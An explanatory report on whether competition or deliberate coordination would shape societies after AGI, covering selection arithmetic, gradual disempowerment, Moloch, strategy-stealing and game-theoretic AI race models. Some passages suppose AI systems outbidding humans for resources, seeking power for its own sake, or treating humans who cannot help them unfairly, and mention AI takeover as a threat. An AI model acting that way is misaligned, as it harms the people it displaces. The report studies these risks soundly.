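# Competition, Coordination and the Long-Run Future After Advanced AI

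## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than humans can. Since the late 1990s, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have debated what would shape societies over the long run once AGI existed. One possibility is competition, in which the firms, states and AI systems that grow fastest or fight best would determine how societies develop, whether or not anybody wanted the result. Another is deliberate choice, through agreements between rivals or an authority above them. The debate is about which is more likely to prevail, what arrangements could last, and whether a lasting one would be good for humans.

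This report's definition of AGI follows Guive Assadi's paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, from the Center for the Governance of AI. The definition sets a threshold only for cost and quality, and does not specify whether the machines are conscious or what goals they have.

### Why obedient AI would not settle the matter

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or owners intend. A complete solution would still leave open which owners and which goals prevail. Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025) separates labour, the values that direct the labour, and the things valued. When a parent hires a security guard, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith thinks AGI would make human labour uncompetitive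 almost everywhere, but human values could still direct the machines, as the parent's values direct the guard. Those values would have to compete with other values. An owner who refuses to lie or exploit others may lose to one who does both, even if each owner's machines obey perfectly.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Labour receives about 60% of US national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so firms depend on the same people as workers and customers. AI that replaces workers ends this dependence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and a firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. The result is gradual disempowerment, in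 which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, even if no machine disobeys anyone.

People might notice and resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be hard because companies that gain from automation can spend the proceeds on influencing policy and opinion. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that societies also interpret disruptive technology, organise against it and fight over it, sometimes before it arrives. This makes an unopposed slide less credible, but it does not show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička offers his historical parallels only as a guide to recurring patterns. Even if a country's citizens forced restraint on its industry, the country would still face rivals whose citizens had not done so.

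### Equilibrium, shocks and selection

An equilibrium is a situation in which no actor can do better by changing only its own behavior. It can be a situation that no one likes. Game theorists usually show this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two actors each choose, without a binding agreement, whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each of two rival states might cooperate by keeping a small arsenal or defect by building a large one. The stag hunt has the same structure, with one payoff changed.

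| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 each | 3 each |
| One defects alone | 5 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator | 2 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator |
| Both defect | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival cooperates gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the rival defects, the state gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting scores higher either way, so both states defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. An enforced penalty can remove the temptation to defect, which goodwill or better information does not. If every defector loses more than 2 points, a lone defector ends up with less than 3, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other side does.

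The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Here a lone defector gets 2, which is less than the 3 from joint cooperation, so neither side gains by defecting if it is sure the other will cooperate. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a lone cooperator gets nothing, which is less than the 1 from mutual defection. If *p* is the chance that the other side cooperates, cooperating brings 3*p* on average and defecting brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so cooperation is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half. Rivals in this position need reassurance more than punishment. Much of the argument about arms races, including races to build AI, is about which of these games the rivals are in, and therefore whether a state would gain from being the only one to race.

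An arrangement can be an equilibrium and still collapse at the first shock. Two stag hunters who are each 90% sure that the other will cooperate will keep hunting stag together if nothing disturbs them, but a false rumour that cuts their confidence to 40% will lead both to hunt hares instead. A lasting arrangement between states would have to survive larger shocks, including new weapons, financial crises and changes of leader.

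Selection is a separate test. It is the process by which the types that grow or survive best come to make up more of the whole. The definition of equilibrium takes the actors and their wants as given, whereas selection changes who the actors are. Suppose 99% of the world's wealth belongs to owners who spend part of their income on things they enjoy and whose holdings grow at 2% a year. The other 1% belongs to owners who reinvest everything and whose holdings grow at 4%. This is an equilibrium because no owner would gain, by their own standards, from changing their policy. Yet the reinvestors would own half of the wealth after about 237 years.

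### Two ways competition can do harm

The prisoner's dilemma describes negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. Carlsmith's everyday example is the arms race, in which both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. Such competition is hard to end in practice because rivals often cannot make believable promises about what they will do later (a commitment problem), but each has a reason to seek an agreement.

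The other harm is that good values may lose to other values even where the competition wastes nothing. Carlsmith considers this harm more difficult and complains that writers often conflate the two. The optimistic view rests on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that actors with good values can copy any rival's winning strategy and so have no inherent disadvantage. For example, someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can gather resources exactly as a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would, and differ only in how they use them.

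The assumption fails if some rival gains an edge by doing what good actors will not do. Carlsmith's main example is power-maximising agents, or "locusts", which want growth and resources for their own sake. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to do this because it wants the material, and it would sign an agreement to stop the waste, but the locust would not, because it wants to burn resources. Good actors also have more ordinary handicaps, such as refusing to deceive and needing to protect fragile human bodies. Coordination among willing actors does not remove these handicaps, so they would have to prevent such rivals from arising or contain them. The size of the handicaps is unknown, and Carlsmith says that for locusts it depends partly on the physics of space colonisation.

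### What "good for humans" can mean

People often use different standards when they argue about whether an outcome would be good for humans. This report distinguishes four. Survival means that humans continue to exist. Material comfort means that they have secure access to food, shelter, health care and the other goods of a decent life. Political influence means that they can still change the rules they live under and direct a meaningful share of society's resources. The persistence of human values means that what people care about, such as friendship, beauty, knowledge and the relief of suffering, still guides a substantial part of what happens, whether humans or AI systems do the work.

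An outcome can meet some of these standards and fail others. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" disempowerment in which people live well on investments or state payments while almost all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. People in this outcome have comfort but lack influence. In the "absolute" version, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities, which puts their survival in doubt too. Human values could also survive human extinction if machines shared them and carried them on. A benevolent ruler might secure survival, comfort and many cherished values while giving citizens no say. Keeping a job is not one of the standards, and Carlsmith doubts that a good long-run future should depend on people remaining economically necessary.

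### Evolutionary futures and the three conditions

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He compares that future with what the dominant actors would have picked if they had been able to steer. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and so do markets and elections if people set them up on purpose. Assadi's definition leaves open whether an evolutionary future is good or bad. His historical model is the spread of farming, which left early farmers worse fed and more diseased than foragers but supported larger populations, and those populations took over the land.

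He names three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage but that people do not want. It would be one form of what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can solve all major coordination problems. Under strong multilateral coordination, separate powers would agree on the same kind of ban and enforce it among themselves. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, coordinated in this way on a small scale in the 1970s, when they limited licences and rotated fishing spots without an outside enforcer. Strong defensive advantage, where holding territory or resources takes much less effort than seizing them, would let a community ignore its competitors. Some foragers on remote islands kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them.

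Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. They are not Assadi's and rest on no data. Suppose world government has a 0.5 chance of appearing. If it does not appear, strong coordination has a 0.5 chance, and if that fails too, strong defensive advantage has a 0.3 chance. The chance that all three are absent is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175, or 17.5%. The later figures must be conditional on the earlier failures. Rivals probably distrust each other in a world that could not form a government, so coordination is less likely there than it would be in general.

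The result is a lower bound because a world government or a treaty system might exist and still fail to steer. Assadi also assumes that neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first. A 10% chance of either would lower the 17.5% figure to 15.75%.

The bound holds only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, and that premise is open to doubt. If the probability in that case were 60%, the bound would fall to 10.5%. Assadi acknowledges that practices that put a society at a competitive disadvantage can survive for a long time. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, at some expense to their economies, and religions and constitutions have outlived the circumstances that produced them. He replies that today's slack may be temporary. Incomes are far above subsistence, and technology changes too fast for selection to settle on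 the practices best suited to it, but both could change. This reply is stronger over many thousands of years than over the first century after AGI. Assadi calls nearly all the specific material in his paper "very speculative", and he defends only the modest claim that nobody should rule out an evolutionary future without being very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold.

### From space colonists to the post-AGI workshops

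The modern discussion began outside AI policy, with Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which modelled how selection might determine the behaviour of interstellar colonists. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) examined the danger that unchecked evolution could eliminate forms of life that people value. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson treated the outcome as dependent on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi later framed the question similarly.

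The first Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria took place on 14 July 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference ICML. Rylan Schaeffer's *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025) lists its organisers as David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, who had all worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They wrote in their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), that they hoped to learn which good equilibria are stable, "if any". At the workshop, Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly, and Liam Patell answered with a model in which two competing states can sustain their citizens' welfare.

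The following month, Duvenaud (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI. The best plan he could find was to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. He added that doom was not obvious, and he wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses. This is one organiser's judgement of a young field, and a convincing plan may still exist.

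A second workshop followed in San Diego in December 2025. In a keynote there, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), Millidge described a world of many competing AIs as still underexplored compared with a world under a singleton. The organisers scheduled the third workshop for Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. In their call for applications, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026), they still asked whether any equilibria preserve human values that bring no competitive advantage.

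### Why the evidence is indirect

No society has run on AGI for a generation, let alone for the centuries it would take to test claims about selection or a world government. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes for direct observation. Some reason from the logic of selection or build game-theoretic and economic models, whose conclusions are exact but depend on their assumptions. Others study the history of rivalry between societies, the growth of states, and the record of treaties and shared resources. Those cases are real, but in all of them rulers and markets still needed people. Experimenters put people and AI agents into small versions of competition and coordination problems, but only for hours or days and with low stakes. The conduct of AI companies and governments shows how actual rivals behave under pressure, though only before AGI. Experts' proposals and forecasts address the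 period after AGI directly, but can't draw on observations of it.

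## Theoretical arguments that selection will decide

Several writers have argued from first principles that unrestrained competition would determine the long-run future regardless of what people wanted. Their arguments all rely on small differences in growth compounding. They disagree mainly about who the competitors would be and what could stop them.

### How a small difference in growth builds up

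A type's share of the whole rises when the type grows faster than the average. If *s* is the type's share, *g* its growth rate and *m* the average growth rate of all types, weighted by their shares, then *s* changes at the rate *s* × (*g* − *m*). The formula applies equally to species, firms, investment strategies and families of AI systems, whether or not anybody likes the type that is growing.

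Suppose two populations start at equal size and grow at 3.0% and 2.9% a year, compounded continuously. After *t* years, the faster-growing population is e^(0.001*t*) times as large as the slower one. After 1,000 years it is about 2.7 times as large and makes up 73% of the total. After 10,000 years it is about 22,000 times as large, and the slower population is a tiny share of the total even though it kept growing.

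No physical population could reach the 10,000-year figure. At 3% a year, a population that began as a single atom would outnumber the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe after about 6,100 years. Growth in anything made of matter must therefore slow or stop, and if both populations stop growing, the ratio between them stays constant. For example, two populations that stop after 1,000 years stay at 73% and 27%.

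If the faster population multiplies by *K* before growth ends, and the slower one's growth rate is lower by a fraction *d*, the final ratio of the faster population to the slower is *K*^*d*.

| Growth rates per year | Final ratio if the faster type grows 10^13-fold | Final ratio if it grows 10^40-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% and 2.9% | 2.7 | 22 |
| 3.0% and 2.7% | 20 | 10,000 |
| 3.0% and 1.5% | 3.2 million | 10^20 |

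A ceiling on growth therefore protects types with small handicaps much better than types with large ones. It also protects a type only if that type's holdings are secure. If rivals can take land or machines from each other, one type can keep gaining at another's expense even when the total is fixed.

This arithmetic follows from the definitions, so it needs no observations. It shows that even a tiny disadvantage can matter, depending on the size of the gap, whether successors inherit it and how long growth lasts. Nobody has measured these for a world with AGI, so arguments from selection are conditional, and their strength depends on how likely their premises are.

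### Colonists at the frontier

Hanson worked out one such conditional argument in detail in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, partly to guide the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Hanson pictures colonies that settle at "oases" such as stars, gather resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Dust and cosmic rays destroy most seeds on the way. The first seed to land owns the oasis, because nobody can enforce a property claim against travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The expected number of seeds that a colony delivers to the next oases is

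*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the colony's resources after fixed costs, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip.

Suppose *G* were 2 at the frontier. A colony there could launch earlier, with half the resources, and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead of the others and become the new frontier. This would continue until *G* at the frontier fell to 1, when colonies had turned all their spare growth into speed and only one seed from each survived on average. Colonists would also devote many resources to making seeds tougher. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, a seed that can penetrate twice as far survives one time in a million, so a million tough seeds produce as many survivors on average as a trillion plain ones.

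Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In his account, colonists use up the resources that support fast growth and ignore the rest. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up with the frontier instead of staying to build stable civilisations.

The derivation requires that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies be free to act on their values, and that the expansion last long enough for the fastest colonists to separate from the others. Hanson assumes unchanging technology and does not model agreements among colonies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson noted that genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but that there is little coordination in nature on larger scales. Interstellar colonists might coordinate more.

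Hanson thinks the most serious omission from his analysis may be slower waves of settlers with other preferences. At any moment, a second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would have covered about half as much space, since 0.79³ ≈ 0.49. Most settled space eventually lies far behind the frontier, so most later inhabitants need not share the values of the settlers who spread fastest. However, slower settlers would have to live on the resources the first wave left.

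### Minds without leisure or consciousness

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom applied similar reasoning to minds that can be copied and edited, such as software emulations of human brains. People spend time on humour, love, games, art and conversation. An emulation that cared only about work could earn more than one that spent time on these things, and could pay for more copies of itself. If nothing limited copying, such workers would eventually make up nearly the whole population.

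In his other scenario, consciousness disappears. A mind might find it cheaper to buy arithmetic from a specialised module than to do its own, and later to buy planning and judgement in the same way. If this continued, the economy could become a network of efficient modules, perhaps with technology far beyond today's but no conscious minds to enjoy it.

Bostrom argues that leisure and consciousness could stop being useful even though evolution produced them. He suggests that some of the activities people value may have evolved as displays. Dancing or telling jokes well, for example, demonstrates health and intelligence because it is hard to fake. Agents that could inspect each other's abilities directly, or rely on a trusted test, would not need such displays. A trait that was useful to primates can become a disadvantage in other surroundings, just as whales lost the feet their ancestors had.

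Assadi adds that the same pressure could change what digital minds want. They might become more committed to their work, take more joy in it, or become more afraid of doing it badly. These minds could all be equally productive, so selection for output alone does not determine which of them would exist. Yet a world of joyful workers is much better than a world of frightened ones. If competition changes the decision-makers' goals before anyone stops it, a later world government would lock in the changed goals.

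### Multipolar traps

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) extended the worry from space and software to ordinary institutions. He described multipolar traps, in which people competing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. Once some do, the others must follow or lose. Everyone ends up roughly where they started relative to their rivals, but without what they sacrificed.

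One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste lowers every farm's income by $1. If all the farms pollute, none makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches off his filter then earns $999, while the others get $699. Each farmer gains $299 by switching off, whatever the others do, so without enforcement all the farms end up earning nothing again.

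In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi counts fourteen such scenarios in Alexander's essay, including repeated prisoner's dilemmas and auctions in which bidders massively overpay. Zvi also objects that people have competed throughout history and still have leisure, art and kindness. Alexander attributes this to four things that have held competition back: surplus resources, the physical limits of human bodies (even a slave owner must let workers eat and sleep), the need for firms and politicians to please customers and voters, and people's ability to sometimes coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three, because machines do not need sleep and could replace both workers and customers.

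*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander's conclusion depends on treating people as 100% selfish, and that it would be much less gloomy if they were only 95% selfish. We can check this with the fish farms. Suppose a farmer counts each dollar a rival loses as five cents of his own. Switching off the filter saves him $300 and costs him $1 directly, plus 5% of the $999 that the others lose, or about $51 in all, so he still switches it off. He would keep it on only if he valued a rival's dollar at about 30 cents or more, or had about 6,000 neighbours instead of 999. Mild altruism can therefore be enough when the harm falls on many people, but it is not always enough in a small group.

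Even if most farmers are generous enough not to pollute, the few who do pollute earn more and can buy out their neighbours. This selection can make the average owner more selfish even though nobody has changed their mind. As a remedy, Alexander proposes a "Gardener", a single power that optimises for human values over the whole universe. He doubts that an authoritarian state on Earth would be enough, because unrestrained foreign societies could outcompete it.

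### Copying the winner's strategy

Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay does not adequately separate competition that hurts everyone from competition that good values lose. The fish farmers in the essay illustrate the first kind, since they all want clean water and an enforced rule would help them all. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption bears on the second kind, because it concerns whether good values would lose even a competition that wasted nothing.

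The strategy-stealing argument takes its name from a proof about board games. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use the same method, so the second player can't have one. Christiano applied the idea to influence over the long-run future. If people with good values start with 99% of the world's resources, and can do with them whatever a rival could do with the other 1%, they should be able to keep about 99% of the influence. The proof works for Hex because both players have the same moves, but the equivalent condition in the world is an assumption that needs checking.

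Bargaining helps when both sides want to use the resources for something. Suppose two civilisations are racing to claim a galaxy with 100 units of resources. If racing uses up 40 units and leaves each side with 30, both gain by agreeing to stop and take 50 each. A civilisation that wants happy lives and one that wants paperclips could make this agreement. They would still face the commitment problem, which game theorists have studied in detail.

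If the rival is a power-maximising agent that values the burning itself, rather than a paperclip maximiser, no agreement makes both sides better off. In the race, this agent burns 70 units, 40 of them for speed, and the good civilisation keeps 30. The agent will accept only a deal that lets it burn at least 70, which leaves at most 30 for the other side. An agent that wanted long-run power more than immediate burning might still make a deal to avoid losing ships in a war, so the example applies fully only to the most extreme rival.

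Carlsmith concedes that choosing this rival is a little unfair, because he can pick the value system that is hardest to bargain with out of all possible ones, and real competition may never produce it. But he also thinks selection could move a population towards it step by step, without anyone designing it. An actor that starts to want growth for its own sake has less reason to stop growing and spend its resources, so it may gain slightly on actors that want growth only as a means.

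He lists other ways the assumption may fail, besides those involving honesty and the protection of fragile human bodies. If the most competitive methods involve exploitation or tyranny, copying them would compromise good actors' values but not their rivals'. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. An actor that does not mind what its successors value need not spend resources preventing value drift, the gradual change of goals. And an actor that acts before it has thought things through may get ahead, even if doing so is a mistake by its own standards.

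Some of these handicaps matter more than others. Honesty puts a society at a disadvantage, but it also attracts trading partners, so a reputation for keeping promises could offset some or all of the loss. Ignoring value drift is less of an advantage if software makes drift easy to prevent. The advantage of haste may be harder to offset. If a few years' lead in launching space probes decided who owned distant galaxies, a society that spent those years reflecting on its values would lose the galaxies permanently.

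Carlsmith thinks the record of liberal success over the past century, which some people find reassuring, covers a small sample of the possible political strategies. The whole sample comes from a period when states needed educated workers.

### Expanding now and spending later

The main reply to the fear that good values must lose out to competitors is that people who hold them can delay their spending. If an owner's assets return 3.0% a year and the owner spends 0.1% of them each year on good causes, the assets grow at 2.9%, the slower rate in the opening example. An owner with the same values could instead reinvest everything, grow as fast as any rival, and spend the money once growth ends.

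This policy might put a civilisation at very little disadvantage in colonising space. A civilisation that wants happy lives could send out the same self-copying probes as a power-maximising rival, with extra instructions to start creating those lives once no unclaimed territory is left. The instructions might take up a billionth of each probe's data storage. If they slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over a journey of 10 billion light-years. These figures are guesses, but even if the delay were a million times larger, the gap would be 10,000 light-years, about a tenth of the width of our galaxy.

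The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach and probes can claim only those within a few billion light-years. Small differences in speed therefore have only a limited distance over which to add up, whereas in an endless universe the slightly faster probes would eventually surround the others and take nearly everything. The incentive to burn resources for speed also falls as the remaining territory shrinks, and a civilisation that wanted to use its resources would have no reason to burn the last ones it reached.

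This reply works best for people who care only about the final outcome. It does not help with values that apply during the race, such as not enslaving others or feeding people who are alive now. The cost of feeding people could still become small relative to the economy. If the economy grew to 1,000 times its present size, spending the equivalent of today's entire world output on human needs would take 0.1% of income. If all income would otherwise have been reinvested, producing growth of 3% a year, this spending would reduce growth to 2.997%. Physical safety is a harder problem, because a rival can threaten a biological population even when that population is cheap to support.

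Patience also requires goals that stay the same for a very long time. Human institutions have been bad at this, partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi expects AGI to do better because AGI systems need not age, error-correcting codes can preserve complicated goals exactly, and a system that drifted could be reset to an earlier copy. A power-maximising civilisation could preserve its goals in the same way, so this technology makes patient good actors possible but no more likely than patient bad ones.

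After the race, even a patient society that finally turns its territory into art and happy lives may have to defend it against neighbours that turned theirs into weapons. If defence takes few resources, the society loses little by having waited. If a stronger army can take nearly any territory, every owner has to keep arming and never gets to use its resources for what it values.

### What the winners might be like

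Another reply is that the result might not be bad even if selection does decide. Carlsmith points out that even "locusts" would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent. Their civilisation would contain a great deal of consciousness if any mind that can model the world and reflect on itself is conscious. Researchers do not know whether that is true or whether consciousness is an optional feature of brains like ours, which Bostrom's modules could do without. Consciousness alone would not make the outcome good, since the selected minds might suffer. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, which seem easier to separate from usefulness.

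Beren Millidge, whose keynote considered many competing AIs, suggests that competition may favour values that people would recognise. One plausible mechanism is that agents that deal with each other repeatedly gain from keeping promises and punishing cheats. Human fairness and loyalty probably arose partly under such conditions, and AI systems that traded with one another for centuries might develop similar values.

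However, this kind of cooperation benefits only parties that need each other. An AI system has no commercial reason to be fair to a human who can neither help nor harm it, and Carlsmith notes that the powerful often treat the weak badly. AIs that could inspect one another's code might also cooperate without anything like affection. Millidge's suggestion therefore gives more reason to expect that familiar values would survive among machines than that those machines would treat people well.

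Competition may also have no single winner. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and that strategy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Growth rates then depend on which rivals are present, and shares can rise and fall in cycles instead of converging on one type. This weakens the case for expecting a universe filled with identical replicators, but it does not protect any particular value, because a type that loses to A, B and C still disappears.

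### Whether selection would have time

Selection can also be too slow to matter. A type that starts with 1% of the total and grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the rest needs about 4,600 years to reach half. With an advantage of 2 points it needs about 230 years, and with 10 points about 46. Few practices would keep their advantage that long if new technology kept changing which ones were best, as Assadi thinks it does today. He cites the saying that generals always fight the last war, which implies that wars change faster than armies adapt.

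AGI could speed up both invention and the spread of an advantage. New inventions might arrive every month, but software can copy itself in hours. A family of AI systems that outgrew its rivals by 1% a week would go from 1% to half of the total in about nine years. The outcome depends on the ratio of how long an advantage lasts to how long it takes to spread, and no one knows whether AGI would raise or lower that ratio.

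Rapid change also has less effect on general traits than on particular practices. A factory layout or a form of government may suit only one level of technology, but willingness to reinvest, copy oneself and take unclaimed resources is useful at almost every level, so its advantage could build up through many technological revolutions. Carlsmith and Hanson worry most about these traits.

Selection on inherited differences requires successive generations, not just time. In Hanson's model, the seeds make short hops between oases, and variants can arise and compete at each stop. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with long-range settlement, which involves few generations and uses limited resources. If one civilisation sent identical probes directly to thousands of distant galaxies, the probes would have few descendants, so faster variants would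 have little chance to emerge. Selection between civilisations would still be possible, but only if several had started expanding before any of them had claimed most of the reachable space.

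## Game-theoretic models of coordination between rivals

Rivals can avoid the outcome competition would otherwise select if they can agree on limits and keep to them. Game theorists have studied when rivals can do this without a higher authority, and several researchers have applied the same methods to races to build advanced AI. These researchers disagree about whether such a race is avoidable, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much the winner would gain, how dangerous it is to rush, and what would happen if nobody raced.

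### How repetition sustains cooperation

Both sides defect in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. If they expect to meet again, each can punish the other's defection later. In each round, a side receives *R* if both cooperate, *P* if both defect, and *T* if it alone defects. Each side gives the next round a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. Suppose both play grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting forever.

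Cooperating in every round is worth *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *w*). Defecting brings *T* once and *P* in every later round. Cooperation pays at least as well if

*R*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* and rearranging gives

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the payoffs *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the weight must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. A state with a weight of 0.9 values endless cooperation at 30 and defection at 14, so it cooperates as long as its rival does.

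The weight depends on both patience and the chance of another round. Suppose two states have a weight of 0.9 from one year to the next, but each year there is a 50% chance that one of them gains an AI lead so large that it wins permanently. The effective weight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below 0.5. Cooperation is then worth about 5.5 and defection about 5.8, so the agreement fails. This calculation leaves out what the states receive after one of them has won. Leaving this out does not change the comparison if defecting has no effect on who wins, but if defecting makes victory more likely, the temptation to defect is greater.

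Faster detection can make the agreement sustainable. If each state could discover and answer a defection within a month, the same yearly figures would give an effective monthly weight of about 0.94, far above the threshold. This works only if a month of cheating brings no more than a month's gain, which would not be true if a month's head start could decide the race.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects defection has no reason to cooperate alone. Cooperation also unravels if both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect in it. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. Mistakes can also end cooperation. If false alarms occur once in 20 years on average, grim trigger ends cooperation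 after about 20 years even if nobody cheats. More forgiving strategies survive such errors but make cheating more tempting because they punish it less.

### Why rivals fight when fighting is costly

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so the political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states ever fight. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger state would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. On average, war is then worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker one. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. Fearon gave three reasons why they might still fail to agree on such a division.

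Private information is one reason rivals fail to reach a bargain. A state knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does, and it has a reason to exaggerate them to get better terms. A rival that suspects a bluff may offer too little to a state that was telling the truth. This could be a serious problem while nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Speed and openness don't have to go together, however, and competitors in a hurry have reasons to hide their progress.

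Another reason is the commitment problem. Suppose a state could secure 50 a year by fighting now. If it waits, its rival will build AGI and then need to concede only 20 a year. The rival could offer all 100 this year, but its promise to keep giving 50 a year after that isn't credible, because nothing will force it to do so. After three years, the state would have received 140 by waiting and 150 by fighting, and the gap would grow by 30 each year. Full knowledge of each other's strength doesn't solve this problem, since both sides already agree about what will happen.

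The remaining reason is that some stakes, such as a throne, are indivisible. Fearon considered this less important in practice because states can usually compensate each other with something else. Sole control of the first superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task, also looks indivisible, but rivals could jointly own the project that builds it or agree that neither will build it. They would find it harder to trust each other to keep the agreement.

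In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), Fearon modeled a repeated game in which two states choose each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms deter attacks, make conquest possible and give them leverage in other disputes. By threatening to return to heavier arming, the states can keep their arsenals much smaller and cooperate on a great deal. They cannot disarm completely, because a conquered state cannot retaliate. Only existing weapons can deter conquest, so some wasteful arming remains. A decisive AI lead would likewise remove the rival's ability to retaliate.

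### Races for a single prize

The best-known early model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

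If everyone knows the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, *d*, over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which is then its chance of a safe victory. It prefers this to losing if *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d*/*e* exceeds 1. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and its rivals think losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity, *e*, falls to 0.4, the same leader can choose 0.5.

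Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams generally make a disaster more likely, and so does more information about capabilities. A team that can see how far behind it is knows how much safety it must give up to catch up. This result is not evidence against inspections in general, because the teams in this model cannot make agreements that inspections could verify.

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race of many steps in which teams can respond to one another. A team that ignores safety moves *s* times as fast as a careful one, but with probability *p* it causes a disaster and loses its winnings. In the simulated population of 100 teams, some are always careful, some are always careless, and some start carefully and then copy their opponent's previous move. Teams tend to imitate those that earn more.

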